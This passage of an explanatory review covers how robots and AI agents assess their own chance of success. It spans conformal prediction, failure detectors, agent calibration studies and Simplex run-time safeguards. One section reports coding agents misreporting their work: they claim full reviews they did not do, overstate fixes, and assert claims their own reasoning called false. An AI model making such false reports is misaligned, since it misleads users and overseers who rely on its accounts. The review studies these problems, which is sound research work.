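KnowNo doesn't require the language model to be well calibrated. If the model often gives the correct option a low probability, the cut-off drops, more options pass, and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with, while still reaching the guaranteed success rate. They used 400 past cases and chose a slightly stricter cut-off so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for every later use of that cut-off. Designers therefore don't have to collect new cases each time.

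The steps of a plan are not independent cases, because each step changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. The robot then applies the same cut-off at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole plan.

The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the past cases. If the designers collected those cases in tidy kitchens, it does not apply in a cluttered one, or when the camera has since gone blurry. It also assumes that the person gives the right answer, which a tired nurse may not. It covers only the choice of plan, so a robot can correctly choose the plastic bowl and then drop it. *LBAP*, a 2024 follow-up that describes KnowNo as a basic baseline, addresses a small part of this last problem by adding an estimate of whether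 each action is feasible.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 90% guarantee is an average over situations. If one instruction in ten concerns medicine, a robot could get all of those wrong and everything else right, and still meet the guarantee. Designers could calculate a separate cut-off for medicine if they collected enough medical cases.

### During the task: checking the controller's assumptions

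Once the robot is moving, it can compare its model with what is happening. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this called assumption-alignment tracking. The designer lists every assumption the robot's programs depend on, writes a small check for each one, and uses the results of past runs to learn how violations affect the outcome.

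Their simulated robot had to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. Three programs controlled it, each with its own assumptions:

| Program | Some of its assumptions |
|---|---|
| Mapper | The image is current and has little noise; the robot is blue, the charger is red, and nothing else has those colours |
| Planner | The map is right; nothing else moves; a path to the charger exists |
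| Controller | The wheels respond, drive straight and turn at the expected speed |

As the robot drives, each check reports whether its assumption holds, and the software averages recent reports to smooth out noise. It then searches its records for the 15 past moments with the most similar pattern of violations. For each one, it looks up how much longer the rest of the run took than the planner had expected. In the later version by Cao and colleagues, the predicted finishing time is

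$$\hat T=t+\eta R$$

where t is the time elapsed, R is the planner's estimate of the time remaining, and η is the ratio of actual to expected remaining time in the past run.

For example, a robot with a limit of 220 seconds has been driving for 60 seconds and expects to need another 100. It will be on time if η is at most 1.6. If the 15 past moments are equally similar and η was at most 1.6 in nine of them, its estimated chance of success is 9/15, or 60%. Otherwise, the more similar moments count for more.

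Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the noise and distortion in the camera image and the speed and straightness of the wheels. Runs with more assumption violations per second took longer, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.89 depending on the maze. They then used the records from two mazes to predict the outcomes in the other two. The assumption checks predicted success or failure better than chance before the robot had moved. Measures of progress, such as average speed and distance covered, took longer to become useful but were also accurate by halfway through the time limit.

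Gautam and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to drive the robot and over 2,700 to check its assumptions. A designer may not need all of the checks, because one fault often violates several assumptions. In these mazes, the camera checks alone did nearly as well as the full set. The only assumption the team did not check was that the camera was in the right place, which they found too difficult to test.

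Cao and colleagues also added noise to the camera image 60 seconds into a run. The estimate based on assumption checks fell at once, but the estimate based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. In another test, a real robot arm had to arrange blocks while a person kept moving each block just before the arm could grasp it. The estimate based only on assumption checks predicted success, because the check for moving objects malfunctioned and the training runs included nothing like this. The progress measures showed within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was making no progress. The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together.

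### Judging when to believe the prediction

A robot can also estimate whether its own prediction is right. Cao and colleagues trained a second program, which they call a second-level assessor, on four inputs:

- how far the current pattern of violations is from the nearest ones in the records
- how confident the original prediction is
- the time used so far, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task the robot has completed.

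A robot's prediction of success is more trustworthy if the robot has seen similar conditions before and has nearly finished its task. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In navigation, it distinguished right predictions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.939 and a calibration error of 0.7%. For the block-arranging arm, the AUC was 0.948 and the calibration error was 2.6%.

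Cao and colleagues compare these results with the original predictor's lower AUCs, but the figures are only roughly comparable. The original AUCs measure how well the robot separates successes from failures, while the new ones measure how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones. A robot could combine the predictor and the assessor, for instance by treating a prediction of success as a warning when the assessor rates it as probably wrong. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of doing this to later work.

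No single input was enough to predict success well. The best was the share of the task completed, with an AUC of 0.686 in navigation and 0.754 for the arm. Distance from past experience had an AUC of only 0.606 and 0.634, but it still helped, because removing it from the full set reduced the AUC from 0.939 to 0.913 in navigation and from 0.948 to 0.912 for the arm. The assessor also needs extra training data and a measure of progress, which is hard to define for a task such as keeping an old man company.

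### Failure detectors for learned controllers

Assumption tracking requires someone who knows what the controller assumes, and for many new robots nobody does. One example is a robot run by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30–60% at new ones. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the network as it runs and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing.

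Some of these detectors, such as FAIL-Detect, a 2025 system by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, learn only from successful runs and treat anything unusual as a likely failure. This means researchers don't have to collect failures, which is slow and can break things. According to SAFE, the two best detectors in FAIL-Detect's tests were LogpZO and RND, which each use a neural network to model normal data. The controllers in those tests each did a single task.

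SAFE learns from failures as well. It reads the numbers in the last layer of the robot's own network, just before they become movements. In a plot of these numbers for one model, failures from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the numbers entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot. A small network learns to turn the numbers into a failure score. Its training needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.

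The SAFE team tested the detectors on four combinations of robot model and simulated tasks. These are the average AUCs for some of them:

| Detector | What it looks for | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Unusual internal data | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| LogpZO | Unusual internal data | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| STAC-Single | Abrupt changes in planned actions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Internal data typical of failure | 0.81 | 0.78 |

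SAFE lost the least accuracy of the three detectors that learn from internal data. An AUC of 0.78 still means that a failed run gets a lower failure score than a successful one about 22% of the time. In two of the four combinations, other detectors did slightly better than SAFE on unseen tasks.

SAFE sets its alarm using a form of conformal prediction. It records how the failure score changes over time in successful runs and sets a limit above those curves. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the limit is high enough that a new successful run should stay below it from start to finish 95% of the time. This controls the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures. Because the team calibrated the limit on tasks from training, the 5% rate isn't guaranteed on new tasks, where the robot fails most often. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more reliable in changed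 conditions by training and calibrating them on altered versions of familiar situations.

An operator could also combine detectors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which has one part that looks for erratic actions and another that uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. This division is much like the one between Cao and colleagues' assumption checks and progress measures. Two detectors catch more failures than one, but their false alarms can add up. If each gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the pair could give one in up to 10%.

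### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the robot can still stop. Sentinel detects failures as they happen and doesn't try to predict them. *ActProbe* (2026) claims that SAFE also can't detect a failure until it occurs, though the paper presents a rival method.

ActProbe reads the actions that the network sends to the robot, so it needs no access to the inside of the network. Its developers report that it raises alarms before a failure becomes visible, and that it has a 9% lead in AUC for early detection on unseen tasks. *Foresight* (2026) uses a learned model of the world to estimate the risk of the next few planned actions, and *ReAP* (2026) also estimates risk from the robot's actions. A detector that uses the robot's actions could in principle warn that the robot is about to tip the pot, while one that only looks at the current image has to wait until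 the pot tips.

An early alarm is hard to evaluate, though. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares monitors on simulated tasks. On two sets of tasks, the monitor that raised alarms sooner raised 29–38% of them before the failure began, compared with 7–21% for a slower one. Some of those early alarms may have been real predictions, but others may have been false alarms in runs that happened to fail later, and counting those as correct would overstate the detector's accuracy. In one comparison, the better monitor detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began.

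Evidence from real robots is more limited. In a task with cups, the best monitor in the same study caught 8 of 14 failures and gave one false alarm. Its AUC was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.90, so it may have been no better than guessing. An operator stopped failing attempts early, so the monitors had only about two seconds of data in which to detect each failure after it began. *PREFAIL* (2026) adds that existing tests use slow-moving arms and don't mark the last moment when someone could have stepped in. An alarm that seems early in these tests may come too late on a faster robot.

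### After the task: deciding whether it worked

Once the robot puts the pot down, it records a success or a failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines cases in which a robot's success check passes even though the task failed. The false success then enters the training data as an example to imitate, so the robot learns to repeat the failure.

False successes also make the robot overestimate its own ability. Suppose the soup robot makes 100 deliveries and spills soup in 30, but its check only confirms that the pot is on the table and misses 20 of the spills. The log shows 90 successes, so the robot predicts a 90% chance of success for the next delivery, when the true chance is 70%. If its owner tests that prediction against the same log, it will look well calibrated.

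Labelling failed runs as successes could also make failure detectors less reliable. SAFE sets its alarm limit from successful runs. If some of these were really failures with high scores, the limit will be too high and the detector will miss similar failures later.

A better check needs a sensor that can detect the difference between success and failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* compares two kinds of evidence in simulation, readings from the robot's joints and gripper, and camera images. It warns that the joint and gripper readings are fragile evidence. The soup robot's wrist sensor could in principle detect a spill as a loss of weight, but it might miss one if its cable were chafed. A camera over the table would show the puddle either way. For the most important deliveries, someone could also review a random sample of the recorded successes and count the spills.

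### Whether predictors are blind to new kinds of failure

The most serious criticism of all these methods is that they predict by matching current readings to earlier outcomes, so they have nothing to compare a new kind of failure with.

In one test, Cao and colleagues damaged the simulated robot's wheels about twice as severely as in any training run, so that it drove in circles. The checks detected the violations immediately, but the robot kept predicting that it would reach the charger in time and lowered its estimate only much later. In the cup task, four attempts failed at the first cup, and the monitor missed all of them because the robot stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

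Novelty detectors need no examples of failure, and the wheel damage was the kind of unusual event they look for. But *SAFE* argues that a general-purpose robot meets new tasks all the time and can do many of them, and in its tests novelty detectors did worse than the SAFE detector on unseen tasks. As a compromise, *RAFAIL* (2026) looks for novelty only in the relationships between objects, such as a cup and the hand that should be holding it, and uses the controller's own estimate of which relationships matter. A strange mug in a normal grip might then not set off an alarm.

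SAFE's detector works on tasks it never learned from, which suggests that failures in different tasks resemble one another. The result is good evidence that the detector can recognise a dropped object in a new task. It is much weaker evidence that it can recognise new kinds of failure, because the tests held back whole tasks rather than types of failure. For example, a robot might drop a pot in training and a mug in the test, which is the same kind of failure. A stricter test would remove every dropped object from the training data and then count how many drops the detector caught.

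Measures of progress address the criticism better. They detected the person moving the blocks, although no training run had included this, because almost anything that stops a robot from working also slows it down. But they detect problems only after a delay, and they miss any harm that doesn't slow the robot, such as a splash on the old man's sleeve.

The wheel-damage result also has a more specific explanation. Cao and colleagues' predictor always uses the 15 nearest past moments, however far away they are, and scales their weights to add up to one. In the maze version, all past moments beyond a certain distance get the same small weight. When all 15 are that far away, scaling gives them equal shares, so the estimate becomes a simple majority vote among irrelevant cases but looks as confident as one based on close matches. A program could avoid this by giving no estimate when the nearest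 match is too far away. The second-level assessor partly addresses the problem by using distance as an input, but Cao and colleagues report no test of it on a kind of failure missing from the training data.

Distance helps only if the new failure changes something the robot measures. With the cracked forearm, the readings match those from a hundred successful deliveries, so the predictor will output a high chance of success until the arm breaks.

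## How well AI agents predict their own success

The robot that had to choose between a plastic and a metal bowl used a language model to pick its next step. If a language model also plans the soup robot's deliveries, whether the robot sets off may depend on the model's estimate of the chance of success. Language models already make such estimates in software agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a file editor and a command line. An agent's estimate can determine whether it accepts a job, whether it continues when the work goes badly, and whether it reports that it has finished, which may be all that the person receiving the report checks.

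Most of the evidence comes from coding, where automated tests show whether the work succeeded. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of predictions with outcomes. Collecting that much data from a delivery robot would take months.

### Three experiments with coding jobs

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. They told the models not to solve the tasks yet and warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in separate sessions. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but most of them still ranked the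 tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did.

The second experiment offered each model nine paid jobs in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and the model could decline any job. Half the jobs came from a set of 271 tasks that every model had solved, and half from a set of 193 that every model had failed. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

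Even on the ninth job, every model's average estimate was above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made about zero profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its estimates had fallen only a little and it was no better at ranking the jobs, but it turned down more of the ones it rated lower.

To find out whether the estimates or the decisions were at fault, Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated the jobs a model accepted from those it declined. They did this separately for each level of profit w that the model had reached. The thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. At the threshold probability p, accepting and declining should be worth the same to the model, so

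$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

where u is the value the model's choices imply for each level of profit. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 when profit is zero. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the formula gives u(−1) = −4, so losing the first dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. Someone who cared only about average profit would use a threshold of 0.5.

The models' choices were therefore roughly rational given their estimates. They lost money because those estimates were inflated, although a high threshold can partly make up for this.

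The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks, though. A model that accepts nearly every job will fit a low threshold, whatever its reasons for accepting them. The formula also makes u rise with profit for any threshold between 0 and 1, so a rising u adds no evidence beyond the consistent thresholds. Each model also had to write its estimate immediately before its decision, on the same line, so the estimate may have influenced the decision in a way it wouldn't in ordinary work, where agents seldom write one down.

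The third experiment tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate of its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task.

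Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' rankings improved at first but ended up worse than they started. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their estimates on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise reports that uncertainty early in a long research task can't predict failure. This may be because agents often switch lines of search partway through.

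### Asking an assessor to look for faults

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harder coding tasks to three models released in late 2025. The tasks required changes to about four files on average, and the models solved between 22% and 35% of them. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. It could read the code but not run it. In one version, the researchers prompted this second copy to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

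The table gives the amount by which the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, followed by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model and actual success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 35 points, 0.62 | 39 points, 0.58 | 26 points, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 77 points, 0.53 | 55 points, 0.51 | 40 points, 0.57 |
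| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 37 points, 0.64 | 34 points, 0.55 | 20 points, 0.64 |

Before the work, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so its estimates could hardly differ between tasks. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, although the finished code should have provided more evidence. With only 100 tasks, these differences in AUC could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises the assessor's confidence. In one task on a web browser's dark mode, the assessor first estimated a 45% chance of success because the developer would need to know an exact setting name. After reading a sensible-looking solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

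Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For example, an ordinary assessor gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding assessor traced what happened to the data afterwards, found that another part of the program would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

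GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for working solutions and 12 for broken ones, so searching for bugs made it less optimistic about both. Fitting a curve to past results would have corrected its estimates more easily. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working solutions and 16 for broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. A larger drop for broken solutions is desirable because it helps separate good work from bad, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model.

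Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much, because models often agree on wrong predictions. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

In a small comparison with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own solutions higher estimates than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's solutions above its own. Both were overconfident whether they assessed their own solutions or the other model's, so favouritism towards their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

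### How tools affect confidence

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs a short program and returns the result. They tested a small language model without tools, with tools, and after training it to use them. To measure overconfidence, they took only the questions that the model got wrong in all three versions and averaged its stated confidence:

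| Questions | No tool | Tool | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ), with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA), with search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024), with code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Varied maths (MATH-500), with code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues explain that search results are noisy and can seem to support a wrong answer, while running a program gives definite feedback. If the program crashes, the model has evidence that something is wrong.

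The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Search was always paired with factual questions and code with mathematics, so the subject could account for part of the difference. The comparison also covers only one model, with 3 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models in commercial agents. An average confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still very high.

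Running code exposes only the errors that the code checks for. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents report a job as done once the tests they wrote pass, even if those tests miss a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood the request may well write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. The soup robot has a similar problem when it checks only that the pot is on the table.

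### Agents that underrate themselves

Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident as it worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked it to estimate its chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. The drop didn't help to identify failures, since estimates fell slightly more for attempts that eventually succeeded than for those that failed. A rule that stopped work whenever the estimate dropped would also have stopped attempts that would have succeeded.

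Forecasting agents, which research a question and estimate the probability of an event, can also distrust their own reasoning. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from a test of Claude Opus 4.6 by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and past general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many as the primaries. The agent multiplied the two figures and got 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance that turnout would exceed 1.3 million. More than 2 million people voted.

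The agent was right to call the ratio unstable, because the result was barely above the limit and the true ratio turned out to be over 1.8. Schwarz thinks the agent backed away from a correct conclusion, but its mistake was to treat the instability as a reason to expect a low turnout. An unreliable ratio could be too low as easily as too high, so an estimate of a little over 50% would have fitted the agent's evidence better.

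In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution but gave it only an 8% chance, and the Council then adopted one that way. It also gave a 10% chance to direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, which then happened. These examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how often it is underconfident. Events with an 8% chance should happen 8% of the time, and a search of the worst forecasts will find some of them. One of Schwarz's four cases is actually an overconfident forecast, since the agent gave an 85% chance to a fall in the Argentine peso that didn't happen.

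An agent can also underrate its speed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they would take to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Neither could predict which programs would take longer. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the program, and Opus's estimates were closer because its work happened to take about that long.

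### Whether more capable models know themselves better

The newer results give some support to the idea that self-knowledge improves with capability. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models for their chance of success before command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 is a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the results were:

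| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence | Implied average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |

The most capable model was the least overconfident. But the models' average estimates differed by only 9 percentage points, while their actual success rates differed by 31. If every model estimates about an 80% chance of success, the most capable one will be closest to the truth even if it is no better at judging itself. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

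A strong model can look modest because a model near the top of the scale has little room to overrate itself. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to score its program from 0 to 100 after finishing work, before it could see the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. Among the models released since mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to some programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, whose programs did very well overall, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, and gave 86 to programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. On one program, though, both newer models guessed about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5. These tests were preliminary, and the agents gave scores rather than probabilities.

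Suvarna and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving three models the same work to judge. For each task, the models were asked to pick the attempt most likely to be correct from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. A random choice would be right 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would be right only 85% of the time because some tasks had no correct attempt. GLM-5.2 was right 64.6% of the time and the two small models about 55%. Since all three judged the same attempts, their own success rates can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that a more capable model can be better at recognising correct work, though GLM-5.2 was judging another model's work rather than its own.

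More capable models are not always better at predicting their own success. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 earned less than any of the Sonnet models, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident during long tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares more recent models on questions that require research. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Both are very capable, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

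Models can also be badly calibrated at the limit of their ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that estimated its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates for 87 problems averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved three of the eight problems to which it gave 80–89%, and two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60%. A mathematician could use the estimates to choose which problems to try first, but shouldn't treat them as accurate probabilities.

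No one seems to have repeated Barkan and colleagues' three experiments on models released since mid-2026. Cuadron and Gupta tested some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but measured unnoticed mistakes instead of stated probabilities. Ten agents each worked through 280 series of 20 coding requests, and each request built on the code the agent had already written. The agents received no feedback, and hidden tests checked every submission.

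The best agent, Opus 5.5, completed 84% of the individual requests and finished 67% of the series with everything working. Astra scored 75% and 53%, and the older Opus 4.8 scored 66% and 39%. More capable agents made fewer mistakes, but all ten submitted wrong work as finished. Missed mistakes also made later work harder, since requests that built on a mistake failed about twice as often as those that built on working code.

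Cuadron and Gupta asked five models, including Astra, to judge finished code without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time. In a separate test, after each failed request, they told the agent only that its work had failed and gave it one chance to fix the work. The average share of series of requests completed rose from 51% to 59%. The agents could therefore fix some of their mistakes, but had left them in place because they judged the work finished.

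Training may matter more than general capability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training that rewarded a small model for stating probabilities close to the outcome of its attempts at text games and online shopping. The model's AUC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. It learned mainly to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

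The reward needs careful design. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the model then loses the squared difference between its stated confidence q and the outcome. A right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues use a reward that keeps the two apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\,[1-(1-q)^2] & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt]-\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

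The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. Every right answer gets a reward of at least 1 and no wrong answer gets more than 0, but accurate confidence still increases the reward in both cases. Training with rewards for calibration reduced calibration error by up to 68% and raised the AUC by up to 17%. These gains came from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading model would improve, but they show that models of this size can get better at assessing themselves.

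### Mistaken reports and knowingly false ones

An agent that reports success after failing may have misjudged its work, or its report may contradict its own earlier conclusion. Both mislead the user, and comparing the report with the result doesn't show which one happened. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a claim of success a "lie" if re-running the checks proves that the task failed, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether the agent knew it had failed.

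False reports are common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. Nothing suggests that the agent had noticed this before the user complained, so it looks like an honest misjudgement.

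An agent's claim about what it did is easier to check than its claim that the work is correct. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, all short enough to take in at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 53% of these incomplete runs it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

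Here the agent's own record contradicts its report, which makes an honest mistake less likely but still possible. An agent can lose track of which files it opened, or repeat a false claim from an agent to which it delegated work. An agent that underrates its work can also make false reports. Claude Opus 5, which underrated its programs in *AgentTime*, falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs, about the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol.

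Other cases look worse because the agents claimed to have done more than they had. *sudo L7* (2026) describes a task in which Opus 5.5 reported that it had fixed the labelling of fraudulent payments while known problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed less but listed what it couldn't fix, and it did better on the test. In *DecepEval* (2026), researchers pressured an agent to deliver and warned it that honestly reporting unmodified code would lower its score. The agent still described the defect correctly as it worked, but then overstated how much it had completed.

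That experiment suggests a way to tell whether an agent is honestly misjudging its work or claiming success for the reward. A researcher can change the reward for claiming success while keeping the task and the evidence the same. The agent's report should change only if it depends on the reward. The researcher can also ask for a private estimate, with no penalty for admitting failure, and compare it with the report. If an agent reports success but privately gives the code a 20% chance of working, overconfidence can't explain the report.

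An agent's choices are further evidence of whether its estimates are sincere. In Barkan and colleagues' paid jobs, the models lost money by acting on their high estimates, as one would expect if the estimates were sincere. Cuadron and Gupta's agents built on their own faulty code, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to them, because each request began a new conversation and the agent had no memory of its earlier work.

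Written reasoning can sometimes show whether an agent's false claim was a mistake. In *Trilemma* (2026), a test in which agents had to explain staffing decisions while keeping a secret, 41 agents made specific false claims, and 20 of those had written beforehand that the claim was false. The other 21 had not, but this proves little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

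Overconfidence and false reporting need different remedies. If an agent succeeds on only 50% of the tasks where it predicts an 80% chance of success, a record of its past results can correct its estimates. The record is much less useful when an agent has found a defect in its work and reports success anyway, because that agent's estimate may already be accurate. In that case, a better estimate would not correct the report, and developers would have to change what they reward.

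## What a machine should do when it cannot trust its self-assessment

Developers can reward an agent for honest reports and train it to give better estimates, but some of its estimates will still be wrong. Engineers could stop relying on them and limit the machine from outside. If a separate device always stops a robot before it hits someone, it doesn't matter how highly the robot rates its own steering. On this view, self-knowledge is unnecessary and engineers should put their effort into the safeguard.

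Some safeguards don't depend on the machine's self-assessment at all. A motor too weak to bruise anyone is harmless whether its controller is right or wrong, and a fence works without any information about the robot behind it. But a robot that serves soup to an old man needs enough strength to lift a 3 kg pot, and it has to get close to him. Its safeguard has to determine from moment to moment when to step in. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and one of its best-known designs is the Simplex architecture.

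### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex to use software that nobody can fully verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. A small checking program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the list always ends up sorted.

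A moving robot can't wait for the result and then undo it. Nor can a checker always tell whether a steering command is correct. But Sha points out that it can be enough to establish that the machine will still be recoverable after carrying out the command. A Simplex system therefore repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
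2. A small program predicts the state the machine would be in after that command.
3. It checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is well within the safe range, the complex controller gets control back.

The switch has to act before the machine reaches its limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. For a robot moving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the simple controller can still stop the robot if

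$$d>v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where τ is the delay before braking starts. If the soup robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a delay of 0.1 seconds, it needs 35 cm. A command that would leave it less than that is one the switch must reject.

Most machines have more than a distance and a speed to keep within limits. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's original paper, describes the usual solution. Let x list how far each quantity, such as position, speed or tilt, is from its target. Engineers look for a matrix P and a number c such that every state with

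$$x^{T}Px\le c$$

is within the machine's limits, and such that the left-hand side keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. A machine that starts inside this region then stays inside it and settles at the target. The region is an ellipsoid, and the switch acts at its edge.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on the one from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

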